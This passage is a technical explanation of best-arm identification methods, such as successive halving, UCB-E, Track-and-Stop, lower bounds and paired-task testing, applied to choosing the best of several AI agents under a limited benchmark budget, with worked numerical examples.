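The chance of choosing correctly between the two finalists depends on whether the tester pools all their runs or uses only those from the last round. Successive rejects always pools them, but halving has been published both ways. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues, 2023) ranks agents by the current round alone in its pseudocode, while *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) uses cumulative averages. Using only the last round's runs makes the proof simpler, because they are independent of the earlier selection, but it discards 300 of each finalist's 700 runs.

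If Agents 1 and 2 are the finalists and the runs are independent, the chances of ranking them correctly are as follows.

| Method | All runs | Last round only |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | 90% | – |
| Successive rejects | 96% | 84% |
| Successive halving | 98% | 93% |

Agent 1 might also drop out before the final, but with pooled data this happens in only about 0.3% of tests under halving, and less often under successive rejects. Over the whole test, halving with pooled data names Agent 1 about 97.5% of the time, close to the 98% for someone who knew the gaps beforehand and divided the runs accordingly. Uniform allocation would need about 5,400 runs to do as well, more than twice the developer's budget.

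Pooling results across rounds helps choose a better agent but doesn't make its reported score more accurate. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that halving leaves the winner's average too high and the losers' averages too low.

Successive halving does better than successive rejects here because only one rival is close to Agent 1, and halving saves more runs for the last two agents. Halving is riskier when many agents are close. If Agents 2 to 8 all had a true pass rate of 65%, Agent 1 would finish in the lower half of the first round and be eliminated in about 16% of tests. Successive rejects would eliminate it in the first phase in only about 1% of tests, since it would have to come last of eight after 135 runs. Later phases would add to that risk, but the agents would have had more runs by then. A developer who expects the agents to be close, as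 with eight versions of the same prompt, has some reason to prefer successive rejects.

When halving selects the wrong agent, it usually selects one close to the best. In the original example, nearly all mistakes select Agent 2, so the average simple regret is about 0.12 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 under uniform allocation. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) supports using halving to find a near-best agent in general. It proves that the number of runs halving needs to find an agent within a given tolerance of the best depends, up to logarithmic factors, on a version of H2 adjusted for that tolerance. The tester doesn't have to choose the tolerance in advance or change the algorithm.

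Lalitha and colleagues add a refinement for agents whose scores vary by different amounts. They divide each round's runs among the survivors in proportion to their variances, so that the averages are equally precise when the round ends. When the variances are unknown, they first give each agent the same number of runs, then use a cautious upper estimate of each variance. In most of their tests, on artificial data and film ratings, this beat all the earlier algorithms. The refinement would hardly change the allocation for the eight agents, whose variances are nearly equal, but it could change it a lot on a benchmark where some agents pass 60% of tasks and others 98%.

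### What the error bounds are good for

Audibert and colleagues proved that successive rejects names the wrong agent with a probability of at most

K(K − 1)/2 · exp(−(B − K)/(L·H2)).

For halving, the bound that Karnin and colleagues proved is

3·log₂K · exp(−B/(8·H2·log₂K)).

In the example, H2 is 800, so the first bound is 7.3 and the second is 7.9. Both are above 1, the largest possible probability, so neither guarantees anything at this budget. The actual probability of error is about 4% for successive rejects. For successive halving, it is about 2.5% with pooled data and about 6.5% with last-round data.

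The proof for successive rejects explains most of the difference. Suppose the tester drops the best agent when i agents remain. Only K − i agents have left by then, so at least one agent ranked i-th or lower is still in the test, and its observed pass rate must be at least as high as the best agent's. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this for any one rival is at most exp(−t·gap²) after t runs each. Eight agents give 28 combinations of phase and rival, and their bounds add up to 0.29, of which 0.26 comes from Agent 2 in the last phase. The true probability for Agent 2 is 0.04, so Hoeffding's inequality already overstates the risk. To get a formula that depends only on H2, Audibert and colleagues then replaced each of the 28 terms with a common maximum, which is 0.26 here, so the total rises to 28 × 0.26 = 7.3.

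A developer relying on these formulas would need about 11,200 runs with successive rejects, or about 100,000 with halving, to guarantee an error of at most 5%. These figures don't show that halving needs nine times as many runs in practice. Lalitha and colleagues attribute the 8 in halving's exponent to the method of proof, and *Halve-Then-Greedy* warns that comparing the leading terms of two guarantees doesn't establish which method fails less often at a given budget.

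The bounds are more useful for predicting how the required budget changes with the problem. Suppose the developer adds eight more agents with true pass rates of 30%. The smallest gap is still 5 points, so uniform allocation needs twice as many runs. H2 stays at 800, because the sixteenth-ranked agent, with a gap of 0.40, gives only 16/0.40² = 100. L rises from 2.218 to 2.881, and log₂K rises from 3 to 4. Keeping the same exponent therefore takes 30% more runs for successive rejects or 33% more for halving, so adding clearly bad agents requires relatively few extra runs, as it does in a race.

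The bounds also show that the risk falls exponentially as the budget grows. In the example, each additional 1,774 runs (L times H2) divides the bound for successive rejects by 2.7. This holds for any set of pass rates with the same H2, and the tester doesn't need to know H2 to run the algorithm. Carpentier and Locatelli later proved that no method that isn't given the hardness can do better on every problem, except by constant factors. *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2023) improved the guarantee for successive rejects on particular sets of pass rates and introduced an algorithm, CR, with an even lower error bound.

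### UCB-E and the need to know H

A fixed timetable can be wasteful. If an agent is doing very badly halfway through a phase, it still gets the rest of its runs for that phase. Audibert and colleagues noted this weakness in successive rejects, and also studied a method that reconsiders after every run. They called it UCB-E, for "upper confidence bound exploration". Each agent has an index,

observed pass rate + √(a/t),

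where t is the number of runs it has had and a is a number the tester chooses. The next run always goes to the agent with the highest index. An agent can have a high index because it has done well or because it has had few runs. When the budget is gone, the tester names the agent with the highest observed pass rate.

The exploration parameter *a* controls how much the tester favours agents with few runs. If *a* is small, nearly all runs go to the current leader. As *a* grows without limit, UCB-E approaches uniform allocation. UCB1, a standard algorithm for maximising total reward, uses essentially the same index, with *a* proportional to the logarithm of the budget. When the goal is to identify the best agent, the probability of error falls exponentially only if *a* grows in proportion to the budget.

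The right proportion depends on the hardness H. An inferior agent's index stays competitive until its bonus √(a/t) shrinks to about the size of its gap, which takes about a/gap² runs. Summed over all agents, this is roughly a·H runs, which must fit within the budget B, so a should be around B/H. The theorem of Audibert and colleagues covers values of a up to (25/36)·(B − K)/H, and at the largest of these the error probability is at most 2BK·exp(−(B − K)/(18H)). In the example, this bound is about 34,000, even less informative than the other two bounds.

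In the example, the largest value of a that the theorem covers is 1.66. With that value, if the observed pass rates always equalled the true ones, Agent 1 would get about 1,900 of the 2,400 runs and Agent 2 about 260. A fixed allocation with those run counts would rank the two correctly about 95% of the time. If a were 9.6, which is four times B/H, Agent 1 would get about 1,180 runs and Agent 2 about 490, and the ranking would be correct about 98% of the time. So the value of a with the best guarantee isn't necessarily the best one to use.

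The developer doesn't know *H*, however, and has to guess it. If the guess is too high, *a* is too small, and the best agent may get no further runs after some bad luck, so its low score never recovers. If the guess is too low, *a* is too large, and weak agents get too many runs. Audibert and colleagues didn't believe that estimating *H* during the test could achieve the same error rate in general.

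A version called Adaptive UCB-E updates its estimate of H at the times when successive rejects would drop an agent. Experiments compared the methods on seven artificial problems with 4 to 30 agents, where the best agent always passed 50% of the time and the budget was roughly equal to H. Successive rejects made substantially fewer errors than uniform allocation or Hoeffding races on every problem. Adaptive UCB-E, with its own tuning constant set to 1, did better still on all seven, including one designed to make it fail, but it has no proven guarantee. *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* concludes instead that methods which discard agents in fixed phases generally do better, both in numerical tests and in theory. A developer who can't estimate H seems to have little reason to risk UCB-E, since successive halving does about as well without any tuning.

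### Scores that settle over time

Halving became popular in machine learning as a way for developers training many versions of a model to stop the poor ones early. Each version's error score changes during training and eventually settles, but nobody knows how fast. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied halving in this setting, where a "run" is a further stretch of training and the goal is to find the version with the lowest final error. An agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks and improves until it levels off would pose a similar problem.

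Races don't work here because the tester can't calculate a confidence radius. A training score may stay flat for a long time and then drop, so the tester can never rule out that a version in last place will end up first. Halving needs no change because the tester only ranks the current scores.

Jamieson and Talwalkar gave a condition for success. Let Tᵢ be the time after which every version's score stays within half of the i-th version's gap of its own final value. From then on, the best version and the i-th are in the right order. Halving is certain to find the best of K versions if the budget exceeds

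2·log₂K · (maximum over ranks i ≥ 2 of i·(1 + Tᵢ)),

with log₂K rounded up. For uniform allocation, K·T₂ is enough, because every version gets as much training as the two best ones need.

If one rival is close and all the others are far behind, a budget of about 4·log₂K·T₂ is sufficient for halving. With eight versions that is 12·T₂, which is more than the 8·T₂ for uniform allocation, but with 1,000 versions it is 40·T₂ compared with 1,000·T₂. Halving may succeed with much less. In Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments, it typically reached similar accuracy about ten times faster than the baseline methods.

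They also counted how many times the tester has to measure a score, since measuring a half-trained model on held-out data can take more computation than training it a little further. With K versions, halving requires at most 2K + 1 measurements, and successive rejects requires K(K + 1)/2. For 1,000 versions, that is about 2,000 compared with about 500,000. The difference matters little for agents with automatic pass/fail checks, because each run already produces a score.

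### When the budget is unknown

Both methods require knowing the total budget in advance. A developer who might get more money or have to stop early can use the doubling trick, running successive halving with a small budget and doubling the budget for each new run until the money or time runs out. The winner of the last completed run is the current choice.

Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that if a budget of B′ would have been enough, the developer needs at most 2B′ to reach a large enough attempt, without knowing B′. This assumes that earlier work counts towards later attempts. If the developer starts from zero each time, the earlier attempts together use almost as much budget as the last one, and the total can approach 4B′. The developer also can't tell whether an attempt was large enough, so the doubling trick can't replace a stopping rule that has a known error probability.

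In 2010, Audibert and colleagues left open the problem of finding a version of successive rejects that needs neither a known budget nor doubling. *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification* (2025) criticises existing doubling methods for discarding earlier samples and proposes Almost Tracking, an algorithm that never eliminates an agent and keeps all the data. The tester can therefore stop at any time, and the algorithm still has a proven error rate.

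### Many candidates or long tests

Halving also starts from a fixed list of candidates. A developer searching for a good prompt can write five or 500, and a longer list leaves fewer runs for each one. Testing many prompts briefly is better if good ones are rare and easy to recognise, while testing a few for longer is better if most are similar. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) called this tradeoff the "n versus B/n" problem in *Hyperband*, where n is the number of candidates and B the budget.

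Hyperband tries several compromises and compares the results. It repeats halving on new random candidates, starting each repetition, or "bracket", with a different number of them. The user sets the most runs any one candidate can get and the fraction that survives each round, which is one third by default. With that default, a maximum of 270 runs and a shortest test of 10 runs give four brackets.

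| Bracket | Prompts remaining in each round | Total runs per prompt by the end of each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27, 9, 3, 1 | 10, 30, 90, 270 |
| 2 | 12, 4, 1 | 30, 90, 270 |
| 3 | 6, 2 | 90, 270 |
| 4 | 4 | 270 |

This tests 49 prompts with about 3,600 runs, provided that earlier runs count towards later totals. Giving every prompt 270 runs would take more than 13,000. Because Hyperband tries several brackets and only one turns out to be the best compromise, most of the budget goes to the others. On a range of model-training problems, Li and colleagues still found Hyperband between 5 and 30 times faster than popular Bayesian optimisation methods, which use past results to decide which settings to try next.

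Those problems have smoother scores than agent tests. After 10 pass/fail runs, a prompt with a true pass rate of 70% has a standard error of more than 14 points, so the first cut in bracket 1 depends largely on luck. The published algorithm also returns the candidate with the best score from any stage. Among 27 prompts that all have a true pass rate of 70%, there is a 54% chance that at least one passes its first 10 tasks, and its perfect score would beat every prompt with 270 runs. A developer using Hyperband for agents should therefore start with longer tests and choose only among the candidates that reached the maximum number of runs.

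## How many runs does any method need to find the best agent?

With a permitted error of 5%, a Hoeffding race typically takes about 51,000 runs to find the best of the eight agents, and the version with iterated-logarithm intervals takes about 22,000. Some of those runs are due to a cautious rule, but others are unavoidable because an agent that passes 70% of tasks and one that passes 65% produce very similar results. To separate the two causes, we can use a lower bound, which is a number of runs below which no method can be as reliable as the developer requires.

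### Telling two sets of agents apart

Lower bounds on the number of runs rely on an argument called a change of measure. Suppose a method picks the best agent at least 95% of the time, whatever the true pass rates are. If Agents 1 and 2 have true pass rates of 70% and 65%, the method will pick Agent 1 in at least 95% of tests. If Agent 2's rate were instead slightly above 70%, the same method would have to pick Agent 2 in at least 95% of tests, and so Agent 1 in at most 5%.

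The tester sees only passes and failures in both cases, so the answers can't differ this much unless the tester can usually tell the cases apart from those results. Agent 1's results don't help, because its pass rate is the same in both. So the tester has to run Agent 2 often enough to distinguish a pass rate of 65% from one of 70%.

How often depends on how much evidence each run provides, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures. For pass/fail results with a true rate x and an alternative rate y, it is

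kl(x, y) = x·log(x/y) + (1 − x)·log((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

Suppose x is 0.65 and y is 0.70. A failure is more likely at the lower rate (35% compared with 30%), so it adds log(0.35/0.30) = 0.154 to the evidence for 65%. A pass is less likely at the lower rate, so it adds log(0.65/0.70) = −0.074. If the true rate is 65%, the evidence for it grows by an average of 0.65·(−0.074) + 0.35·0.154, or about 0.0058, per run.

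For close rates near p, the divergence is roughly gap²/(2p(1 − p)), which is why squared gaps appear in every formula for the number of runs. For rates as far apart as 30% and 70%, kl(0.30, 0.70) is 0.339, so each run gives nearly 60 times as much evidence as it does for 65% and 70%. A gap of the same size also gives more evidence near 100%. The divergence between 90% and 95% is about 0.021, more than three times the value between 65% and 70%, so agents on a nearly solved benchmark are easier to separate than their hardness H implies.

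Kaufmann and colleagues expressed the change-of-measure argument as a single inequality. For any alternative set of pass rates with a different best agent,

sum over agents of (average number of runs × kl(true rate, alternative rate)) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ).

The right-hand side measures how much the answers must differ between the two cases. It is 2.65 for a permitted error of 5% and 4.50 for 1%. In the alternative above, only Agent 2 changes, so the tester needs at least 2.65/0.0058, or about 458 runs of Agent 2. An alternative where Agent 1 alone changes, falling to just below 65%, requires at least about 471 runs of Agent 1.

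### The fixed-confidence bound

A small change to both agents' rates is harder to rule out than a large change to one. Suppose Agent 1's true rate were just below 67.5% and Agent 2's just above it. Each rate has moved half as far as before, so each run provides only about a quarter as much evidence, 0.0014. Runs of both agents count towards the required 2.65, but the tester still needs about 1,860 in total, or 930 of each.

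Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, extended this to any number of agents by considering all alternatives together. They proved that a method whose error probability never exceeds δ needs, on average, at least

T*(μ)·kl(δ, 1 − δ)

runs, where μ is the list of true pass rates and

1/T*(μ) = maximum over shares w of the minimum over alternatives λ of the sum of wₐ·kl(μₐ, λₐ).

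The shares w are the fractions of runs given to each agent. For given shares, the minimum is reached at the alternative that is hardest to rule out. The maximum is reached at the shares that make this worst case as easy as possible to rule out. The proof applies Kaufmann and colleagues' inequality to the worst alternative, then replaces the method's own shares with the best ones.

For Agents 1 and 2, T* is about 702, and multiplying by 2.65 gives the 1,860 runs above. A Gaussian approximation, T* = 8σ²/gap² with a variance σ² of 0.22, gives nearly the same T*. The Hoeffding race typically needs 21,100 runs of each agent, about 23 times as many in total.

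About 475 runs each are enough for Agent 1 to come out ahead in 95% of tests. This is consistent with the bound of 930, which applies to methods whose guarantee holds for every gap. Those methods must collect enough evidence to show that the gap isn't tiny. A tester who always stops at 475 has no guarantee if the gap is smaller. With a gap of 1 point, the better agent would come out ahead only about 63% of the time.

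For all eight agents, solving the formula numerically gives T* ≈ 802 and a lower bound of about 2,120 runs.

| Agent | Optimal share | Runs at the lower bound | Typical runs in a Hoeffding race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3% | 942 | 21,100 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 917 | 21,100 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 135 | 4,670 |
| 4 | 2.7% | 57 | 1,920 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 31 | 1,015 |
| 6 | 0.9% | 20 | 618 |
| 7 | 0.7% | 14 | 411 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 8 | 215 |

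At these shares, the evidence that Agent 1 is better grows equally fast against each of its seven rivals. If it grew more slowly against one rival, that comparison would delay the end of the test, and the tester could finish sooner by moving some runs to it. The six weakest agents together add only about 265 runs to the number that Agents 1 and 2 need on their own.

T* has no simple formula for more than two agents, but for normally distributed results it lies between 2σ²H and 4σ²H. With H = 1,003 and a variance of 0.22, T* is between about 440 and 880. The hardness H is therefore a reasonable guide to the number of runs, within a factor of two.

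### How Track-and-Stop follows the optimal shares

The optimal shares depend on the true pass rates, which nobody knows. Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, Track-and-Stop, estimates them during the test.

1. After each run, update the observed pass rates and calculate the shares that would be optimal if those rates were exact.
2. Run the agent that is furthest behind its share. But if any agent has had fewer than about √t of the t runs so far, run the least tested agent instead.
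3. Calculate the evidence that the leader is better than each rival. Stop when it exceeds a threshold for every rival, and name the leader.

The exception in step 2 gives a good agent that failed its first few tasks a chance to recover.

The evidence in step 3 measures how much better the two agents' results fit two different pass rates than one shared rate. It equals n₁·kl(p₁, p) + n₂·kl(p₂, p), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs the agents have had, p₁ and p₂ are their observed pass rates, and p is the pass rate over all their runs combined. For K agents, a threshold of log(2t(K − 1)/δ) guarantees an error probability of at most δ, even though the tester checks after every run.

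Garivier and Kaufmann proved that, as δ approaches zero, the average number of runs divided by log(1/δ) approaches T*, so no method can do better in that limit. At δ = 0.05, if the observed rates matched the true ones, the eight agents would need about 12,000 runs with the proven threshold, nearly six times the lower bound. Garivier and Kaufmann's simulations suggested that a much lower threshold, log((log t + 1)/δ), is still cautious, but they couldn't prove that it is safe. It would reduce the number of runs to about 4,200.

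Garivier and Kaufmann also compared Track-and-Stop with other methods on two sets of pass/fail options, allowing a 10% chance of error and using 3,000 repetitions. Like a Hoeffding race, KL-Racing drops an agent when its interval no longer overlaps the leader's, but its intervals are based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Chernoff-Racing also runs all surviving agents equally often, but drops one when the pairwise evidence against it, calculated as in step 3, is strong enough. The lower bounds in the table follow from the optimal shares they report.

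| Average runs | Rates of 50, 45, 43 and 40% | Rates of 30, 21, 20, 19 and 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | about 1,740 | about 575 |
| Track-and-Stop (better version) | 3,968 | 1,370 |
| Chernoff-Racing | 4,516 | 3,078 |
| KL-Racing | 9,590 | 3,334 |

In the first set, changing only the rule for dropping agents saves more than half the runs, and choosing the shares optimally adds little to that saving. A developer who wants a simple procedure could get most of the benefit from a race with pairwise comparisons.

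The second set differs because four rivals are almost equally far behind the leader. Every comparison involves the leader, so extra runs of the leader help distinguish it from all four. Its optimal share of the runs is 34%, compared with 25% for the runner-up. No race can match this split, because the tester always runs the last two survivors equally often.

Track-and-Stop also has practical drawbacks. In *A Non-asymptotic Approach to Best-Arm Identification for Gaussian Bandits*, Barrier, Garivier and Kocák (2022) point out that the √t rule is arbitrary and that the target shares can swing widely at the start, while the estimates are still poor. They consider these swings especially erratic when many agents are close to the best. Their alternative runs all agents equally as long as their confidence intervals share a common value, then moves gradually towards the optimal shares. It has a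 guarantee for finite δ, but the proof assumes normally distributed results.

### The fixed-budget bound and its log K factor

Under a fixed budget, researchers long expected the error probability to fall as exp(−B/H), where B is the budget, as the fixed-confidence results suggest. Carpentier and Locatelli proved that no method can achieve this for every set of agents unless the tester has information about H. For any method, there is at least one set of K agents for which the error probability is at least

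(1/6)·exp(−400·B/(H·log K)).

Dividing by log K makes the exponent smaller and the error larger. To reach an error of δ on such a set, the budget must grow in proportion to H·log K·log(1/δ) instead of H·log(1/δ). The extra factor of log K is about 2.1 for eight agents and 6.9 for 1,000.

The proof uses a family of similar problems. In the basic problem, one agent passes 50% of its runs and the others fall below it by up to 25 percentage points. Each variant moves one of the lower agents as far above 50% as it was below, which makes it the best. The further the agent moves, the easier the problem, because the new winner has a larger lead over the others.

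A tester facing the basic problem must run each lower agent often enough to notice if it is really the best. On the easy variants, an error of exp(−B/H) is extremely small, so achieving it takes many runs even for an agent that scores far below the best. The k-th agent needs a share of the budget at least proportional to 1/k, and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K grows like log K. When K is large, these shares add up to more than the whole budget, so at least one agent gets too few runs. Fixed confidence avoids this problem because the tester requires the same error probability on easy and hard problems and continues for longer on the hard ones.

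The bound describes how the budget must grow with the number of agents, but the developer can't use it to decide how many runs to buy. The constant 400 makes the minimum error extremely small at realistic budgets, and with eight agents the theorem applies only at budgets of about 7,000 runs or more. Carpentier and Locatelli also left open whether a method could avoid the log K factor on families of problems that all have similar hardness.

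### Can one fixed-budget method be best for every set of agents?

Track-and-Stop achieves the fixed-confidence bound in the limit for every set of agents with a single best one. Qin (2022) asked in *Open Problem* whether the fixed-budget setting has a similar optimum, and two later papers gave largely negative answers.

Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, compared each method with the best fixed division of runs chosen with knowledge of the true pass rates. He showed that even for two agents with pass/fail results, no single method can match that division for every pair of rates. He proved the same for normally distributed results when there are enough agents, but the constant in his theorem puts that number in the hundreds of billions, so the two-agent result matters more in practice.

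Carpentier and Locatelli state their bound for any method, and their proof doesn't depend on how the tester chooses the winner. But Degenne also describes the bound as covering only methods that name the agent with the highest observed average, which would exclude successive rejects.

Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023) reached a stronger conclusion for two pass/fail agents in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing*. Any method with a lower error rate than uniform allocation for one pair of pass rates must have a higher error rate for another pair.

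The proof uses pairs of agents that are nearly tied. A method that never does worse than uniform allocation must divide its runs equally between such agents, because any other division would do worse for some pair of rates. By the change-of-measure argument, the method's error on a clearly different pair depends on how it divides runs between nearly tied agents whose rates lie between those of the pair. Because it divides those runs equally, it can't achieve a better error rate than uniform allocation on the clearly different pair.

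Dividing the runs equally between two agents is nearly optimal. If their true pass rates were 99% and 90%, a tester who knew both rates would give the weaker agent about 59% of the runs, but this would save only about 3% of the budget in the long run. For 70% and 65%, the best division is almost exactly equal.

Wang and colleagues found a case with three agents where uniform allocation beats successive rejects. If the true pass rates are 50%, 30% and 30%, the error probability falls roughly as exp(−B/70.4) under uniform allocation and exp(−B/71.1) under successive rejects. Successive rejects is weakest at its first cut, when each agent has had only a quarter of the total budget and the best one may come last by bad luck. But the two rates differ by only about 1%, and they apply to very large budgets. In the example with eight agents and 2,400 runs, successive rejects makes less than half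 as many errors as uniform allocation. Wang and colleagues found no adaptive method that outperforms uniform allocation on every set of three or more agents, but they didn't prove that none exists.

### When the possible savings are large or small

A developer can use the fixed-confidence bound to estimate how many runs could be saved by dividing them optimally among the agents instead of equally. With an equal split, every agent must get the 930 runs that Agents 1 and 2 need, or about 7,440 runs for eight agents.

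| Agents in the test | Minimum under uniform allocation | Minimum with optimal shares | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight agents in the example | 7,440 | 2,120 | 71% |
| The same eight and 72 more at 30% | 74,400 | 2,700 | 96% |
| One agent at 70% and seven at 65% | 7,440 | 6,140 | 17% |

In the first two cases, the best agent has one close rival. Each of the 72 extra agents adds about eight runs under optimal allocation, but 930 under uniform allocation. The best agent and the runner-up need 930 runs each under any method, so better allocation can reduce the total by a factor of at most about K/2, where K is the number of agents. For eight agents, that is a factor of four, or 75% fewer runs.

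In the third case, all seven rivals are close, so the tester can't stop running any of them early. The tester can still save runs by giving Agent 1 a larger share, about 28% of the total compared with about 10% for each rival. This can't save more than about half the runs, however many equally close rivals there are. A developer comparing eight small variations of one prompt is probably in this position and would still need many runs with an adaptive method.

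These figures are limits for ideal methods. They exclude the runs needed to learn which agents are close, and the minimum for uniform allocation assumes that the tester also stops as early as possible.

### Ties and near-ties

The lower bound grows without limit as the gap between the top two agents shrinks. Separating a 70% agent from a 69% one requires at least 22,500 runs of each, which would cost about $83,000 in total at HAL's average price. If the two are exactly equal, T* is infinite, and a method with a fixed-confidence guarantee may never stop.

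*Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (Truong, 2025) presents a version of Track-and-Stop that avoids the problem when testers know in advance how many agents tie for first place. It only has to separate the tied leaders from the other agents, not from each other. But developers seldom know that two agents are exactly equal, let alone how many agents tie.

The usual remedy is to accept any agent within a tolerance ε of the best (ε-best selection). The tester then has to rule out only that another agent is more than ε better than the one selected. In a lower bound by Mannor and Tsitsiklis, which Kaufmann and colleagues quote, the terms for the leading agents are proportional to 1/ε², so they stay finite when those agents tie.

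With two agents, the tester needs no adaptive rule and can run both equally often, then pick the one with the higher observed pass rate. The hardest case is a true gap just above the tolerance ε, because below that either choice is acceptable. For pass rates around 70% and a permitted error of 5%, a tolerance of 5 points requires about 475 runs of each agent, 2 points about 2,900, and 1 point about 11,500.

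A developer should therefore set ε before the test to the smallest difference in pass rate worth paying for. If one agent costs twice as much per task as another, a 1-point lead may not justify choosing it, and in that case the developer has no reason to pay for 23,000 runs to check whether the lead exists.

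## What is gained by testing the agents on the same tasks?

The run counts so far apply when the agents' results are independent, as they would be if every agent got its own random tasks. Some tasks are harder than others, so one agent can lead because it got easier ones. If two agents work on the same tasks, the difficulty of those tasks affects both scores and largely cancels in the difference between them. Sharing tasks costs nothing extra, and for similar agents it can cut the number of runs by more than half.

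### The variance of a paired difference

Let X be Agent 1's score on a task (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and Y be Agent 2's score on the same task. The variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2ρ·√(Var(X)·Var(Y)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. It is 0 if the agents pass and fail independently, and close to 1 if they nearly always pass and fail the same tasks. With true pass rates of 70% and 65%, the separate variances are 0.21 and 0.2275, so the variance of the difference is about 0.4375·(1 − ρ). The number of tasks needed is proportional to this variance.

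| Correlation | Variance of the difference | Tasks needed for a 95% chance of the right order | Chance of the right order after 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.438 | 475 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.328 | 355 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 237 | 97% |
| 0.8 | 0.088 | 95 | 99.8% |

With a correlation of 0.5, uniform allocation on shared tasks ranks the top two agents correctly 97% of the time, about as often as successive rejects does on separate tasks (96%).

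The variance also has a simpler form for pass/fail results. If Agent 1 alone passes a share b of the tasks and Agent 2 alone passes a share c, the gap is b − c and the variance is b + c − (b − c)². Tasks that both agents pass or both fail don't favour either agent, so only the disagreements show which is better. At a correlation of 0.5, Agents 1 and 2 disagree on about 22% of tasks. The correlation can't exceed 0.89 for these two pass rates. At that limit Agent 2 never passes a task that Agent 1 fails, so a single disagreement is enough to show that Agent 1 is better, and 59 tasks give a 95% chance of seeing one.

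McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired pass/fail results, therefore ignores the agreements and checks whether the disagreements split more unevenly than coin tosses would. In the HAL records that Srinivasan and Menzies reanalysed, one software agent led another by seven of 48 tasks. If the split was 7 to 0, chance would produce one at least that uneven only 1.6% of the time. If it was 14 to 7, the figure is 19%, although the lead is the same. (Both figures are before any allowance for the number of pairs compared.)

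Testing agents on the same tasks is most useful when the agents are similar, and dropping weak agents helps least in that case. Eight versions of one prompt, for example, probably have close pass rates, but they are also likely to pass and fail the same tasks. If one agent passes 70% of tasks and the other seven pass 65%, successive halving with separate tasks eliminates the best agent in its first round of 100 runs per agent about 16% of the time. With shared tasks, this falls to about 8% if the results of every pair of agents have a correlation of 0.5, and to between 1% and 2% if the correlation is 0.8.

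A Hoeffding race gets none of this benefit, even if all the agents run on the same tasks. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the difference between two scores, which is −1 to 1, so the radius for the difference equals the sum of the two agents' separate radii. To benefit from the correlation, the tester needs an interval based on the observed variance, such as the empirical Bernstein bound. For a single check at δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding radius for the difference shrinks to 5 points after about 2,950 tasks, while the Bernstein radius takes about 1,040 if the correlation is 0.8.

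Pairing backfires only if the correlation is negative, which could happen with two specialists that fail on opposite kinds of task.

### Task noise and run noise

Sharing tasks cancels luck in the choice of tasks, but not the luck that makes one agent pass a task today and fail it tomorrow. To separate them, let q be the share of repeated attempts at one task that an agent would pass. An agent's score variance, p(1 − p), is then the sum of two parts:

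- task noise T, the variance of q from task to task
- run noise R, the average of q(1 − q) over tasks.

If the tester runs m tasks r times each, the variance of the observed pass rate is

T/m + R/(m·r).

The first term shrinks only when the tester adds tasks, while the second depends only on the total number of runs, m·r. For a fixed number of runs, a run on a new task is therefore always at least as good as a repeat, and they are equally good only if all tasks are equally hard for the agent.

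Suppose run noise accounts for 0.07 of each agent's variance and task noise for the rest, and the correlation between Agents 1 and 2 is 0.5. With 300 runs per agent, the standard errors in percentage points are as follows.

| Design | Agent 1's pass rate | Paired difference between Agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, once each | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 150 tasks, twice each | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 100 tasks, three times each | 4.0 | 3.5 |
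| 30 tasks, ten times each | 7.0 | 5.6 |

Repeating tasks instead of adding new ones loses less precision in the paired difference than in a single agent's score, because pairing has already removed much of the task noise. Repeats become worthwhile when new tasks are expensive to write and check. For one agent, the best number of runs per task is √((cost of a new task/cost of a run)·(R/T)), where R is the variance between runs of the same task and T is the variance between tasks. If a new task costs as much as eight runs and T is twice R, the best number is two. Repeats are also the only option left once an agent has attempted every task in the benchmark.

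Run noise also limits the benefit of pairing. If it makes up a third of the variance in scores, even the scores of two identical copies of an agent have a correlation of only two thirds.

*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) used tables in which more than 100 combinations of model and settings had each answered 1,000 questions five times. The distribution of average scores hardly changed between the five runs. That is reassuring for quizzes of this length, but averaging over 1,000 questions hides a lot of run noise in individual answers. With R = 0.07, the standard error from run noise alone would be only 0.8 points. On the 165 questions of GAIA's validation set, the same R gives a standard error of 2.1 points for one agent and 2.9 for the difference between two. R may well be larger for agents that take dozens of steps on the live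 web than for models answering a quiz. So a complete table of single attempts on GAIA can still put the top two agents in the wrong order, even if the developer cares only about those 165 questions.

### Drawing tasks from a finite benchmark

When the benchmark itself is the target, the tester should never draw the same task twice for one agent until all the others are used up. Drawing 500 times with replacement from 500 tasks would reach only about 63% of them. Without replacement, the uncertainty disappears as the untested remainder shrinks. After K of n tasks, the variance of the observed score is

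(p(1 − p)/K)·(n − K)/(n − 1),

if each recorded score counts as final, so that there is no run noise. For an agent that passes 70% of a 500-task benchmark, the standard error after 250 tasks is 2.1 points instead of 2.9, and after 400 tasks it is 1.0 instead of 2.3. The same factor applies to the variance of a paired difference. A simple way to get both advantages is to shuffle the tasks once and give every agent the same order, because the first K tasks are then a random sample that all surviving agents share.

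A finite benchmark also removes the problem of near-ties. With independent runs, a fixed-confidence guarantee requires at least 22,500 runs of each agent to separate 70% from 69%. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions with final scores, 1,000 runs of each agent give their exact benchmark scores. For future tasks, however, the factor (n − K)/(n − 1) doesn't apply, and the standard error after all 500 tasks in the earlier example is still 2.0 points.

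### Synchronized successive rejects

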